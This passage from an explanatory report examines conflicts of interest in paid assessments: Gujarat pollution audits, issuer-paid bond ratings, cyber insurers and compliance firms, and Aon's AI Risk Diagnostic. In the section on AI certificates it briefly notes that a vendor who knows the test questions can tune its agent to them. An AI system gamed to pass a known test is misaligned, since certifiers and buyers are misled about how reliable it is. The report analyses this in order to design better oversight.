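Gujarat adopted only some of this. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee, so plants still bear the cost of the audit but can't choose the auditor or bargain over the price. As of 2019, according to 3ie, the board's officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending academics to remeasure on site. The experiment did not test that version. India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) also leave gaps. They assign auditors to projects at random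 and bar them from auditing their own earlier work, but they also list audits that a project's owner assigns. They leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long, expensive trial to learn that auditors do better when the firms they audit neither choose nor pay them. In his view the old system was an unfairly weak baseline, and some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. He accepted that the trial helped overcome resistance inside the board. The trial also showed that 29 percent of readings were false passes despite rules on auditor qualifications and rotation, a figure that common sense could not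 have supplied.

### Standard and Poor's changes who pays

A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better grade usually lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In those four years, Moody's earned its money from the issuers it rated, while S&P still earned its money from investors.

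Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A change in the economy or in bond quality would have affected both agencies' ratings, so the comparison rules out most explanations that don't involve S&P itself.

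Jiang and colleagues (2011) summarize the average rise as about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a full category. The interest rate fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points), saving the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. That saving implies a bond of around $51 million.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or had lower credit quality. Issuers of these bonds had more reason to want a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would have raised other ratings too.

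The comparison has a limit that the Gujarat experiment did not, because it sets one agency's ratings against another's rather than against later defaults. It therefore can't rule out that S&P was too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, which examines the same switches, notes that a contract between agency and issuer should improve the flow of nonpublic information. Better information could have raised the ratings of riskier companies, about which outsiders know least, but it's harder to see why it would have raised ratings where the fee was large.

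Later work compared ratings with defaults. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Investors partly recognized this and paid less for those companies' bonds.

Charging investors instead of issuers does not reliably fix the problem. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Investors do not always want accurate ratings. Some must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they gain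 from a generous rating on a risky bond that pays well.

### Rating shopping before 2008

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and divided them into slices called tranches. The safest tranches were the first to receive borrowers' repayments, and they usually got the top rating, AAA. Banks also bundled tranches from many deals into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and had those rated too. A bank that issued these securities regularly was a much more valuable client to a rating agency than a company that sold a bond every few years.

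An issuer could ask several agencies for a view and hire the one it liked best, a practice called rating shopping. Shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose the correct AAA share of a deal is 80 percent, and three agencies estimate 76, 80 and 84 percent. Their average is right, but the issuer publishes only the 84 percent estimate, so investors see a rating that is too generous.

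In November 2007 alone, the rating agencies made more than 2,000 downgrades, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis*, an early draft by Benmelech and Dlugosz. The published version, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), found that tranches with only one rater were more likely to be downgraded. Ratings shopping would predict this, since an issuer with a single rating may have sought several and kept the most favorable.

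Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. Shopping alone can't explain this. When a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, an agency adjusted its rating upward beyond what its model supported, a practice they call catering. The two studies used different outcomes, downgrades up to early 2008 in one and defaults in the other, and both practices probably occurred. In either case, the agency was competing for a client who could go elsewhere.

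Other evidence suggests that the agencies had the knowledge to rate more accurately than they did. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on a single agency, where the team that monitored existing CDO ratings judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with issuers. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Like the Gujarat auditors who worked under both systems, the agency had the skill to judge accurately, but its accuracy varied with the incentive.

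Defenders of issuer-pays reply that the ratings still carried information. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) found that higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less than lower-rated ones, even through the crisis. But ratings can be in the right order and still all be too high. An investor who buys an AAA tranche because it is supposed to be nearly riskless is not helped much by knowing that the BBB tranche did worse. Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011) reported on a study of 30 years of Moody's data in which no A-rated government debt defaulted, compared with 1.8 percent of A-rated corporate bonds and 27.2 percent of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Countries and cities paid about half as much for ratings as issuers of less creditworthy debt. These borrowers differ in more than fees, and the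 housing crash probably accounts for much of the 27.2 percent figure, but an A rating plainly did not mean the same level of risk for each type of debt.

### What the reforms left alone

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings up front. This made shopping more expensive, since issuers would pay even for opinions they discarded, but it did nothing about catering. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services an agency could sell to companies it rated. The Senate had voted that year for a board to assign raters to securities like these, but the final act told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and issuers kept the choice of rater. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities.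 All three major agencies still charge issuers, according to Penn State.

### When the same thing should happen to AI certificates

Gujarat's auditors reported a physical quantity, which a second team could measure again ten days later. A bond rating is a forecast, and one default doesn't prove it wrong, so an agency can rate bonds too generously for years before anyone can show it.

An AI assessment usually contains both kinds of statement. Suppose a certifier reports that the contractor's agent got 20 of 1,000 test estimates wrong. A second tester who runs the same version on 1,000 similar questions and finds 60 errors has good reason to doubt the report, because chance would rarely move the count by more than about ten. But no quick check can refute a report that the agent is unlikely to cause a serious loss. Rechecks like those in Gujarat could keep certifiers honest about the first kind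 of statement, provided they record which version they tested and how. The second tester would also need fresh questions, because a vendor who knows the questions can tune its agent to them, just as Gujarat's plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters on those days.

Repeat business increases the pressure, and limiting how long an assessor can keep one client does not remove it. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but a lenient auditor could expect work from other plants that had heard about the leniency. Forced rotation is also inefficient when an assessor needs months to learn a client's systems, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings.

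A good reputation may not solve the problem either. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), found that some Gujarat auditors did good work even under the old system. Those auditors appeared to earn more from both audits and consulting, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that these auditors used their reputation to shield selected clients from the regulator. A respected AI certifier that also sells advice would have the same opportunity.

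The pressure also depends on whether the client can switch assessors, which takes only a few competitors. Three agencies issue at least 95 percent of corporate bond ratings, and two were enough for the catering that Griffin and colleagues found. AIUC, which invites comparison with the rating agencies, will therefore not escape this pressure just because few other firms certify AI agents.

Clients who are assigned an assessor can't switch to another, but they may still be able to skip the assessment. Gujarat's plants risked closure if they filed no audit, yet between a quarter and a third filed none in a given year, and the dirtiest plants were probably more likely not to file. AI certificates are mostly voluntary, so a company that drew a strict certifier could go without a certificate. Proposals to assign verifiers to AI companies will work only if a law, an insurer or a large customer requires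 the verification.

Someone must also act on a bad report. If insurers charged the contractor the same premium whatever the certifier found, even an accurate certificate would give the contractor little reason to fix the agent, just as Gujarat's plants had little reason to cut pollution when they were only slightly over the limit.

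## Cyber insurers and compliance firms that assess security and sell it

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking, such as lost income, ransoms and the cost of investigators. Some insurers change a client's terms according to what an assessment finds, so a company with weak security may pay more or be unable to get insurance. The firm that finds the weakness often also sells the fix or takes a fee from someone who does. This market is the closest precedent for firms that score a company's AI agent and then offer to repair it.

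### Marsh's label for security products

In March 2019 the broker Marsh launched Cyber Catalyst, a program in which eight insurers judged security products. The insurers were Allianz, AXIS, AXA XL, Beazley, CFC, Munich Re, Sompo International and Zurich North America. Marsh's clients kept asking which products to use and whether their insurer would value them, according to Boyce (2019) in *Marsh, Insurers Seek to Provide Cybersecurity Guidance through New Partnership*. More than 3,000 companies were selling such products.

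Vendors paid nothing to enter the Cyber Catalyst program, according to Marsh's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). They submitted test results, case studies, marketing material and any independent reviews they had. The insurers dropped the weaker entries and watched presentations of the rest. They then voted independently, and a product needed six of the eight votes, according to Marsh's *Cyber Catalyst Designated Solutions 2019* (2019). Marsh counted the votes but could not vote, and neither could Microsoft, the program's technical adviser, which sells security products. In the first round the insurers approved 17 of more than 150 entries, Insurance Journal reported.

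The program charged no entry fee and approved about one in nine entries, so it avoided the main problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors. But the judges had other ties to the vendors. Four of the 17 approved products came from CrowdStrike and FireEye. In 2020, each of those companies was also on the approved lists of ten cyber insurers, which sent them clients who had suffered a breach. That doesn't show favoritism, since both were leading firms that a neutral panel might well have picked.

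Marsh and the insurers bore the cost and stood to earn it back from insurance. A company that bought an approved product might get better policy terms, but Marsh's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the general public says that nobody had agreed any benefit in advance and that each client had to negotiate. Any insurer could offer better terms to anyone, but Marsh had worked out policy wording with the eight insurers for its own clients, which gave buyers of approved products a reason to use Marsh. Marsh was already placing more than $930 million a year in premiums for cyber and professional liability cover. Vendors got a label they could use in their marketing.

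The published criteria covered how well a product reduced risk, whether its effect could be measured, and how widely and easily companies could use it. They did not include price, on which the insurers declined to give a view, or require any evidence from claims. Marsh defended the insurers' competence by pointing to their part in promoting seat belts, airbags and sprinklers. But insurers had long loss records for cars and fires, and Forrester's *Cyber Catalyst Brings Minimal Value To Businesses* argued that cyber insurers wanted the program partly because they lacked such records. Forrester called the program a promotional campaign for insurers and vendors and told security staff they could largely ignore the results. Forrester sells its own advice on which technology to buy, so it had little reason to welcome a free list, but it was right that a product does nothing until someone runs it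 properly. Marsh had partly anticipated that objection, since the insurers expected buyers to install each product according to principles agreed with the vendor.

Marsh also refused to name the products that failed, so buyers could not tell a rejected product from one that had never entered. Rejected vendors got private feedback and could try again.

In January 2021, Marsh announced a second round, which approved 15 of more than 90 entries (Marsh, 2021). Marsh described the program as heading into its third year, but no third round seems to have followed, and Insurance Journal's coverage ends with the second. Marsh does not appear to have reported whether buyers of the approved products got better terms or suffered fewer losses.

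By then Marsh had a more direct way to earn money from security products. Marsh's *Cybersecurity* describes a service that applies the company's "brokerage approach" to security vendors and helps clients choose and buy from them. Marsh (2023) also launched Cyber Pathway, a program for small and midsized US companies. Clients filled in Marsh's self-assessment, and insurers including Beazley, Chubb and Coalition recommended security measures. Marsh then helped clients pick products, and the same insurers offered policies with better terms that applied automatically once the measures were in place.

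Cyber Pathway fixed a weakness of Cyber Catalyst by making the reward certain. It also involved Marsh in the client's choice of product, which Cyber Catalyst had not done. Marsh calls its advice objective but does not say on the service's page whether the client or the vendor pays. If vendors pay Marsh a percentage of each sale, it has a reason to recommend expensive products, just as a standard commission gives it a reason to recommend expensive policies.

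### Insurers that rank products and sell them

Coalition and At-Bay sell both cyber insurance and security services, a combination At-Bay calls "InsurSec". Both scan an applicant's systems from the internet for weaknesses such as an exposed remote login. They also sell managed detection and response, in which outside analysts monitor a client's computers around the clock and respond to attacks. Older insurers have also moved toward combining insurance with security services. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) lists managed detection among the services that support its clients.

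At-Bay also ranks other companies' email products by how often their users have an incident. This seems to be the loss-based judgment that Cyber Catalyst lacked.

| Report | Top email service | Top add-on email security product |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google Workspace, 40% fewer incidents than average | Mimecast, 53% fewer than the worst performer |
| 2024 | Google Workspace, 54% fewer than average | Mimecast, 37% fewer than average |
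| 2025 | Google Workspace | Sophos |

The 2023 figures come from At-Bay (2023), and the 2024 figures come from At-Bay's announcement of that year's report. In the announcement, At-Bay's chief technology officer said the company was "uniquely positioned to objectively measure" email products. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) gives the latest ranking. Mimecast's two figures can't be compared, because one is relative to the worst product and the other to the average.

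The claims data behind the ranking belong to At-Bay, and an outsider checking it would need, among other things, the number of clients and claims for each product. The 2025 report used more than 100,000 policy years, according to At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*, but these are divided among all the products. A policy year is one client insured for one year. In an invented example, 2,000 of those policy years belong to users of one product, and 1 percent of clients have an email claim each year. The product should have 20 claims but could easily have 14 by luck alone, and At-Bay would then report 30 percent fewer incidents than average for a product that was exactly average. Google's first place in all three reports is harder to attribute to luck, although the 2024 and 2025 reports drew mostly on the same years of claims.

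An outsider would also need to know who the clients were. Companies that use Google's email may be younger or smaller than those that run their own mail servers, and may have less worth stealing. At-Bay chose whom to insure, so companies it turned away for poor security are missing from the data.

Someone also has to decide which claims to count. At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings* (2024) defines an email claim as one where email was the first step in the attack, including cases where a message that was not itself malicious prompted someone to do something harmful. If an employee pays a fake invoice, the loss depends at least as much on whether the company phones suppliers to confirm new bank details as on its email filter.

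None of this means that At-Bay rigged its rankings, and no evidence suggests that the vendors paid for them. Google hosts At-Bay's 2023 report on its own website, but any company that won such a ranking might do that. The conflict is plainer in At-Bay's 2025 finding that managed detection, which it sells, was the most effective control against ransomware. The finding may well be right. But companies that pay for round-the-clock monitoring probably take more care in other ways too, so they would have fewer claims even if the monitoring did nothing. Only At-Bay has the records needed to separate the effect of the monitoring from that of the other precautions.

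Rival insurers could check the result by running the same comparison on their own claims. At-Bay could also publish the claims and policy years for each product, broken down by client size. Neither is possible yet for AI agents, because hardly any insurer has paid enough AI claims to compare products.

### Approved lists of breach investigators

When a company finds that hackers have broken in, it has to hire investigators within hours. Cyber insurers usually pay for them, as long as the company picks from a list the insurer has approved, called a panel. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, mapped 480 listings on the panels of 24 insurers, which covered only 151 firms, and interviewed 29 people in the business. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, raised the total to 69 interviews.

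A client with a breach calls the insurer's hotline, and the hotline's operator, usually a law firm in the United States, recommends investigators from the panel. Most clients follow the recommendation. They can insist on another firm if they had it added to the policy beforehand, but may have to pay the difference in price. A panel can also include well-known firms that few clients get, because the operator sends most clients to a cheaper firm. This was described in the 2021 study as "bait-and-switch".

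To join a panel, a firm has to agree its prices in advance, and a 30 percent discount was typical. Some firms then made money from the client through software subscriptions. Investigators often install software that monitors the client's computers, and the client can pay to keep it after the investigation ends. Three people separately told Woods and Böhme that more than half of clients did. One firm bought this software at the ordinary price until it noticed how many clients kept it, then negotiated a deal with the maker that let the firm keep everything the client paid above a fixed price.

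In an invented example, an investigation takes 100 hours at a normal rate of $400 an hour, so the 30 percent discount costs the firm $12,000. Half the clients keep the software, and each brings the firm $6,000 a year, which averages $3,000 a year per investigation. The firm recovers the discount in four years. The insurer pays less for the investigation, and the clients who keep the software make up the difference through subscriptions that their policies don't cover.

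A client that has just been hacked may still be better off with the software, since its own protection evidently failed. The lawyers whom Woods and Böhme interviewed thought such selling was unprofessional, while security specialists tend to think that an investigator who leaves a client exposed has failed in their duty. Both can be right, because an investigator can advise a client to buy protection without earning more from one brand than another. Some firms apparently even took a loss on investigations to reach clients, so they needed those clients to buy something.

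The insurer would struggle to notice a worse investigation, because it knows what it paid but relies mostly on what the lawyers tell it by phone. Woods and Böhme suppose that a shallow investigation costs $250 an hour and a thorough one $500. An insurer that can't tell them apart has no reason to pay more than $250, and an investigator paid more could do the shallow version and keep the difference. The need for repeat business limits this, because firms that make serious mistakes stop getting work. But the lawyers who choose the firms care a lot about responsiveness and client communication, and some of these lawyers have no technical training.

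Those lawyers also discourage written reports. In the United States, people who sue a hacked company can demand its documents, and a report listing what the company should have fixed would help their case. One investigator told Woods and colleagues that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Another had a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable". One of the largest US cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5 percent of its claims. Most insurers accepted the lack of reports because a damaging document could raise the cost of a lawsuit they would have to cover.

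Panels also have benefits. A small company with no plan for a breach gets an experienced team at a price it could not have negotiated during an emergency, and the lawyers and investigators already know how to work together. At an online workshop where the researchers presented their findings, one participant called that compatibility a huge benefit, and another thought that good customer service mattered more than a very elite technical team in most cyber claims. But the researchers caution that practitioners, who make their living from the system, have an interest in not blaming their own profession.

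Because of the discounts, many investigators now stay off panels and get their work through law firms, which lets them keep their normal rates, according to IDC (2025), a technology research company. But lawyers then control who gets the work instead of insurers. Coalition's *Notice of Available Panel Providers* (2026) still describes law firms as guiding the response and hiring the investigators. Five of the seven law firms on At-Bay's list were already among the twelve that appeared most often on panels in 2020. Being on a panel is itself a selling point, and Kroll advertises that it is on more than 50.

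### Compliance software and the auditors that come with it

Software companies that want to sell to large customers usually have to show a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls over customer data. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Start-ups often buy software that lists the requirements, collects the evidence and connects them with an auditor.

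The client pays for both the software and the audit, so this is an assessed-party-pays arrangement. The software firm adds a further conflict, even if no referral fee changes hands. An auditor that gets 100 audits a year from one software firm, at $8,000 each, may lose $8,000 if it fails a client. But the software firm competes on how quickly its customers pass, and if they start to complain that the auditor is slow or strict, it can send them elsewhere, and the auditor loses $800,000. The audit report does not mention the software firm, so a large buyer who reads it cannot see how much the auditor depends on that firm.

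Thoropass removes the referral by selling compliance software and auditing the same clients through its own accounting practice, according to YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile. It assigns the auditor on the first day, and customers have reported audits up to 60 percent faster. An auditor who knows the software may save the client time, and other accountants review the practice's work. But the auditor is checking evidence that Thoropass's software collected, for a customer Thoropass wants to keep. Thoropass also covers ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, so companies can already buy preparation and assessment on AI governance from one firm.

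According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of fabricating evidence and referring customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Delve denies this. IANS, which advises corporate security teams, notes that companies that relied on such certificates may be liable if the certificates prove flawed. Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, argues that buyers treat a SOC 2 report as a reason to stop asking questions. Chio has an interest in saying this, because Coverbase sells to the companies that ask those questions, but the claim is plausible, since buyers ask for the report to save themselves work.

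### Whether insurers' requirements reduced losses

Insurers, unlike auditors, pay when a client they approved gets hacked, so they want controls that work. This is the usual defense of insurers that sell security. It is reasonable but incomplete, because a control can work and still cost the client more than it is worth.

In an invented example, the contractor has a 2 percent chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost the insurer $200,000, an expected cost of $4,000. The insurer recommends its own managed detection service at $12,000 a year, which halves the chance. The insurer saves $2,000 in expected claims and, with a profit margin of 30 percent, earns $3,600 on the service. The insurer is right that the service works, but even if it passes on the whole $2,000 as a lower premium, the contractor is $10,000 a year worse off, unless the attack would also cause large losses that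 the policy doesn't cover. The insurer would not provide the service at its own expense, because that would cost $8,400 and save only $2,000 in claims. This is consistent with Woods and Böhme's finding that insurers were willing to pay for investigations but not for fixing the weaknesses that investigators found.

A client can refuse a recommendation it finds too expensive, but it must meet an insurer's conditions to get cover. By 2023, Marsh was reporting that insurers increasingly required certain controls before they would sell a policy.

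There is little evidence that these demands reduced losses. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. For US cyber insurance it rose from 45 percent in 2019 to 67 percent in 2020 and 2021, then fell to 45 percent in 2022 and 42 percent in 2023, according to Aon figures presented by the American Academy of Actuaries (2025). Marlin (2022), a Marsh witness before a US Labor Department council, said losses were coming under control and expected insurers to adjust as clients' security improved. The timing is consistent with the demands having worked, but insurers also raised their prices sharply in those years. If claims stayed the same, a 50 percent rise in premiums would lower a loss ratio of 67 percent to 45 percent.

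*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AIUC's report on insuring AI agents, finds that among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios did 29 percent better than the market on average over eight years. The report argues that accurate pricing can't explain so large a gap, and that mandatory controls, security advice and careful choice of clients must also have helped. But the best quarter of any group beats the average by definition, and the five luckiest insurers would come out well ahead even if luck alone decided each year's results. The comparison would be stronger evidence if the same insurers led every year. The report names two insurers, Corvus and Beazley, that combine insurance with security services and report similarly low loss ratios. However, an insurer can also lower its loss ratio by turning away risky clients, which leaves those clients no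 safer. AIUC sells the same combination for AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

The report concedes that scholars are generally skeptical. Insurance may even encourage crime, because criminals know that an insured company can pay. Woods and colleagues conclude that insurers have so far failed to improve security before a breach, and the missing reports are part of the reason. An insurer that sees an investigator's findings in one claim out of twenty can count its losses but often can't tell which control would have prevented them, so it probably can't know whether the controls it requires or sells are the right ones.

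Industry also funds research on this question, as it did research on contingent commissions. Coalition funded the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025), which examines the link between insurance and security.

Counting attacks instead of dollars would give better evidence. An insurer that planned to require a new control could require it of a randomly chosen half of its renewing clients in the first year and of the rest in the second, then compare how many in each half had a claim. Requiring the control would cost the insurer nothing extra, and the clients who waited a year would be no worse protected than they already were.

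## Aon's AI Risk Diagnostic

On July 27, Aon, one of the world's largest insurance brokers, launched the AI Risk Diagnostic, a tool that scores companies on AI (Aon, 2026). Aon calls the assessment "independent", but the company also earns money from insurance that clients may buy afterwards. Cyber insurers that recommend security products can compare their advice with years of claims. For AI, the usual anchors of history, data and precedent "are weaker", according to a review by the broker Willis described in *AI risk becoming a governance, liability and insurability challenge* (Musselwhite, 2026).

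### What the client gets

The client fills in a questionnaire about its AI governance (who approves its AI and answers for it), lifecycle (how it builds, uses and retires AI), controls, technology and workforce. According to the product's web page, *AI Risk Diagnostic*, Aon then uses the answers to rate how developed the client's rules and controls are, which it calls a maturity analysis. It also does a risk analysis, looking for places where AI creates new risks or makes existing ones worse.

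The client receives an overall maturity score, heat maps that show where its exposure is greatest, and a list of priorities. Aon says it aligned the diagnostic with ISO standards, the EU's AI Act and the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

Aon does not say that it tests the client's AI systems or checks the client's answers. A company could report that engineers review every AI estimate, and presumably get credit for it, even if the reviews stopped months ago. Managers who want a good score could therefore bias the result themselves before Aon does anything.

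Aon is probably independent of the client's AI team and software vendor, which is useful to a board that has heard only from those two. But Aon has a stake in what the client does next, because it offers help with writing policies, analyzing scenarios and quantifying risks on the same web page, and its brokers sell insurance. Bluefin's case was much worse, because it called its advice independent while secretly favoring its owner.

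### How Aon earns its money

Aon's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed with US regulators in February, lists revenue of $17.2 billion for 2025. Of that, $8.5 billion came from Commercial Risk Solutions, which arranges insurance for companies, and $2.8 billion came from reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The revenue table does not separate client fees from commissions.

Aon's *Client Engagement and Compensation Guide* outlines how clients and insurers pay the company. Payment arrangements vary by country, and each Aon service team gives the details in its own terms of business. A client that hires the consulting team for the diagnostic and the broking team for its insurance may therefore have to read two sets of terms.

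Within months of the ban ending in 2010, Aon announced that it would accept supplemental and contingent commissions where appropriate and legal. Steve McGill, who ran the broking business, said Aon wanted to compete "on a level playing field". Two years earlier, McGill had admitted to New York officials that the payments made matters less clear for clients, according to Insurance Journal's *Aon Will Begin Accepting Contingent Commissions Again* (2010).

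Aon lists its other ties to insurers in *Contractual Relationships with Carriers*. It invests in some insurers, and its returns may depend partly on policies that its own clients bought. It also advises insurers on their reserves, strategy and customer satisfaction. Some Aon companies are managing general agents, which insurers pay directly. Aon does not say whether any of these ties involve AI cover, but a client that asks for an AI policy after receiving its score could get a quote from an insurer that Aon partly owns or works for.

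Aon mentions none of this on the diagnostic's web page or in the launch announcement. It gives no price for the tool and does not say whether its brokers see the results. Neither text contains the word "insurance." Aon publishes its statements on pay elsewhere on its website, but a manager who read only about the diagnostic would not learn that the assessor is also a broker that stands to earn commissions.

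### Where judgment enters the score

Aon designed the diagnostic for whole enterprises, so the forty-person contractor would be an unlikely client. The example below instead uses an invented construction company with 3,000 employees and the same kind of AI agent for its estimates. The five areas are Aon's, but the scoring is invented because Aon doesn't publish its questions or scoring on the diagnostic's page.

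| Area | Company's score | Equal weights | More weight on governance | More weight on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 40 | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| Lifecycle | 60 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Controls | 80 | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| Technology | 70 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Workforce | 50 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| **Overall score** | | **60** | **55** | **65** |

The company's score moved by ten points even though its answers stayed the same. An adviser who sells governance projects benefits from the weights that produce 55, while one who wants to please the technology chief who ordered the assessment benefits from those that produce 65. Either adviser could defend the choice, because no set of weights is neutral, including equal ones. Published frameworks limit which topics a questionnaire can leave out, but they leave plenty of room in how to combine the answers. Aon says the tool reflects "Aon's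 view of global best practice".

The choice of questions affects the score even before the answers are weighted. Asking whether a company has a written AI policy suits an adviser who is paid to write such policies, but asking how many of the last 1,000 AI estimates an engineer had to correct would reveal more about how reliable the estimates are. Asking whether the company has separate AI insurance would lower the score of almost every company without it. Not asking whether existing insurance already covers AI losses would make a new insurance policy look more necessary.

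Whether a risk score produces a warning depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose the tool rates the chance and severity of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Errors in estimates get 3 for chance and 5 for severity, for a score of 15. The board sees a red square if red starts at 15 and an amber one if it starts at 16. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports that the Willis Research Network, a broker's research arm, and Rutgers Business School rated eight AI assistants on six qualities, and that none met their "adequate" threshold for data protection. How worrying that result is depends on where the researchers set the threshold.

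The recommended actions are the hardest part to check, because the adviser has to rank very different kinds of action. For the same red square on the heat map, an adviser could put "have an engineer check structural estimates" first and "review insurance" fifth, or the other way round. Aon describes its recommendations as covering governance, controls, compliance and resilience, not insurance. Any advice to buy a policy would more likely come in a later conversation with a broker, after the client had seen the heat map.

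### From the score to a purchase

The construction company's heat map shows red for errors in AI estimates. In this invented example, the company has a 2 percent chance each year of an error that costs $5 million, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. It could pay an engineer $60,000 a year to check structural estimates, which would cut the chance to 0.4 percent and the expected loss to $20,000. It could buy an AI insurance policy for $200,000 a year, with a 15 percent commission. Or it could pay the adviser $120,000 to write AI governance policies.

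| Recommendation | Client pays in the first year | Adviser earns on a fixed broking fee | Adviser earns on commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer checks estimates | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| AI policy | $200,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Governance project | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The company would probably do best to start the engineer's checks and then ask insurers for a price. If an insurer recognized the lower risk and charged $80,000, the company would pay $140,000 for the checks and the policy together, instead of $200,000 for the policy alone. It would also have fewer failed beams. But the broker's commission would fall from $30,000 to $12,000 a year. An adviser on a fixed fee would lose no income by giving the same advice.

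A fixed fee for broking doesn't remove the conflict of interest from the $120,000 project, which pays the adviser the same under both arrangements. The fee also gives the adviser less reason to spend weeks finding an AI insurance policy that the company needs, since the work brings in nothing extra.

According to Marsh's *Compensation guide for US clients*, a client's fee may replace commissions or come on top of them, and the commission rate can vary with the type of policy and the insurer. Contingent commissions, which still depend on thresholds according to Marsh's *Leading the way in transparency*, could further increase a broker's financial interest in a sale. If the $200,000 AI premium took a broker past a threshold, the $30,000 could be the smaller part of what it earned.

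### Willis's claim about refusals at renewal

A red square is more persuasive to a company that believes it might lose its insurance. On the day of Aon's launch, *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that companies without documented AI governance were facing "coverage denials at renewal", and presented the diagnostic as a way to avoid them. Aon did not make the claim about denials in its announcement. Rosanes attributed it to research by Willis, which is part of WTW and competes with Aon and Marsh.

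The claim appears earlier in Recamara's article *AI adoption is outpacing governance frameworks, Willis warns*, which covers Willis's Risk and Resilience Review. Recamara writes that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work, moved from silent AI cover to explicit terms or exclusions. Companies that entered 2026 without documented AI governance now faced refusals, "the report said". It is not completely clear that "the report" means Willis's review, because the previous paragraphs cite a survey by another broker, Gallagher. Recamara gives no number of refusals, names no insurer and describes no survey of renewals.

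Other accounts of the review don't mention refusals. In its press release, *Leaders must move from caution to control as AI reshapes risk* (2026), Willis says only that some insurers are "strengthening underwriting requirements" tied to governance. Musselwhite reports the same. Risk & Insurance covers the review's incident counts, legal analysis and tests of AI assistants, but gives no figures on renewals.

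"Coverage denials" is also ambiguous, because an insurer might refuse to renew the policy or might renew it with an AI exclusion. Losing its liability policy could shut the construction company out of most jobs, while an exclusion would leave it with a gap in coverage that it could fill or accept.

Evidence from elsewhere in the industry makes widespread refusals hard to believe. Ryan Specialty (2026), a wholesale broker, described professional and executive liability insurance in May as "somewhat soft overall", with new insurers competing on price and buyers often able to improve their cover at renewal. Insurers competing for business have little reason to turn away many clients, though they could still refuse a few. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, Sean Burke, a broker at Jencap, said that the vast majority of law firms' professional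 liability policies had no express AI exclusion.

WTW staff have also described a less settled market. In February, Madhok and Lior (2026) wrote in *AI liability in practice*, on WTW's website, that much of the landscape "remains unsettled". In September, Jennifer Wilson, a senior director of cyber at WTW, said "we're relying on silent AI coverage" in cyber and technology policies (Snape, 2026, *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage*). Her statement is hard to reconcile with the market having left silent cover behind by January.

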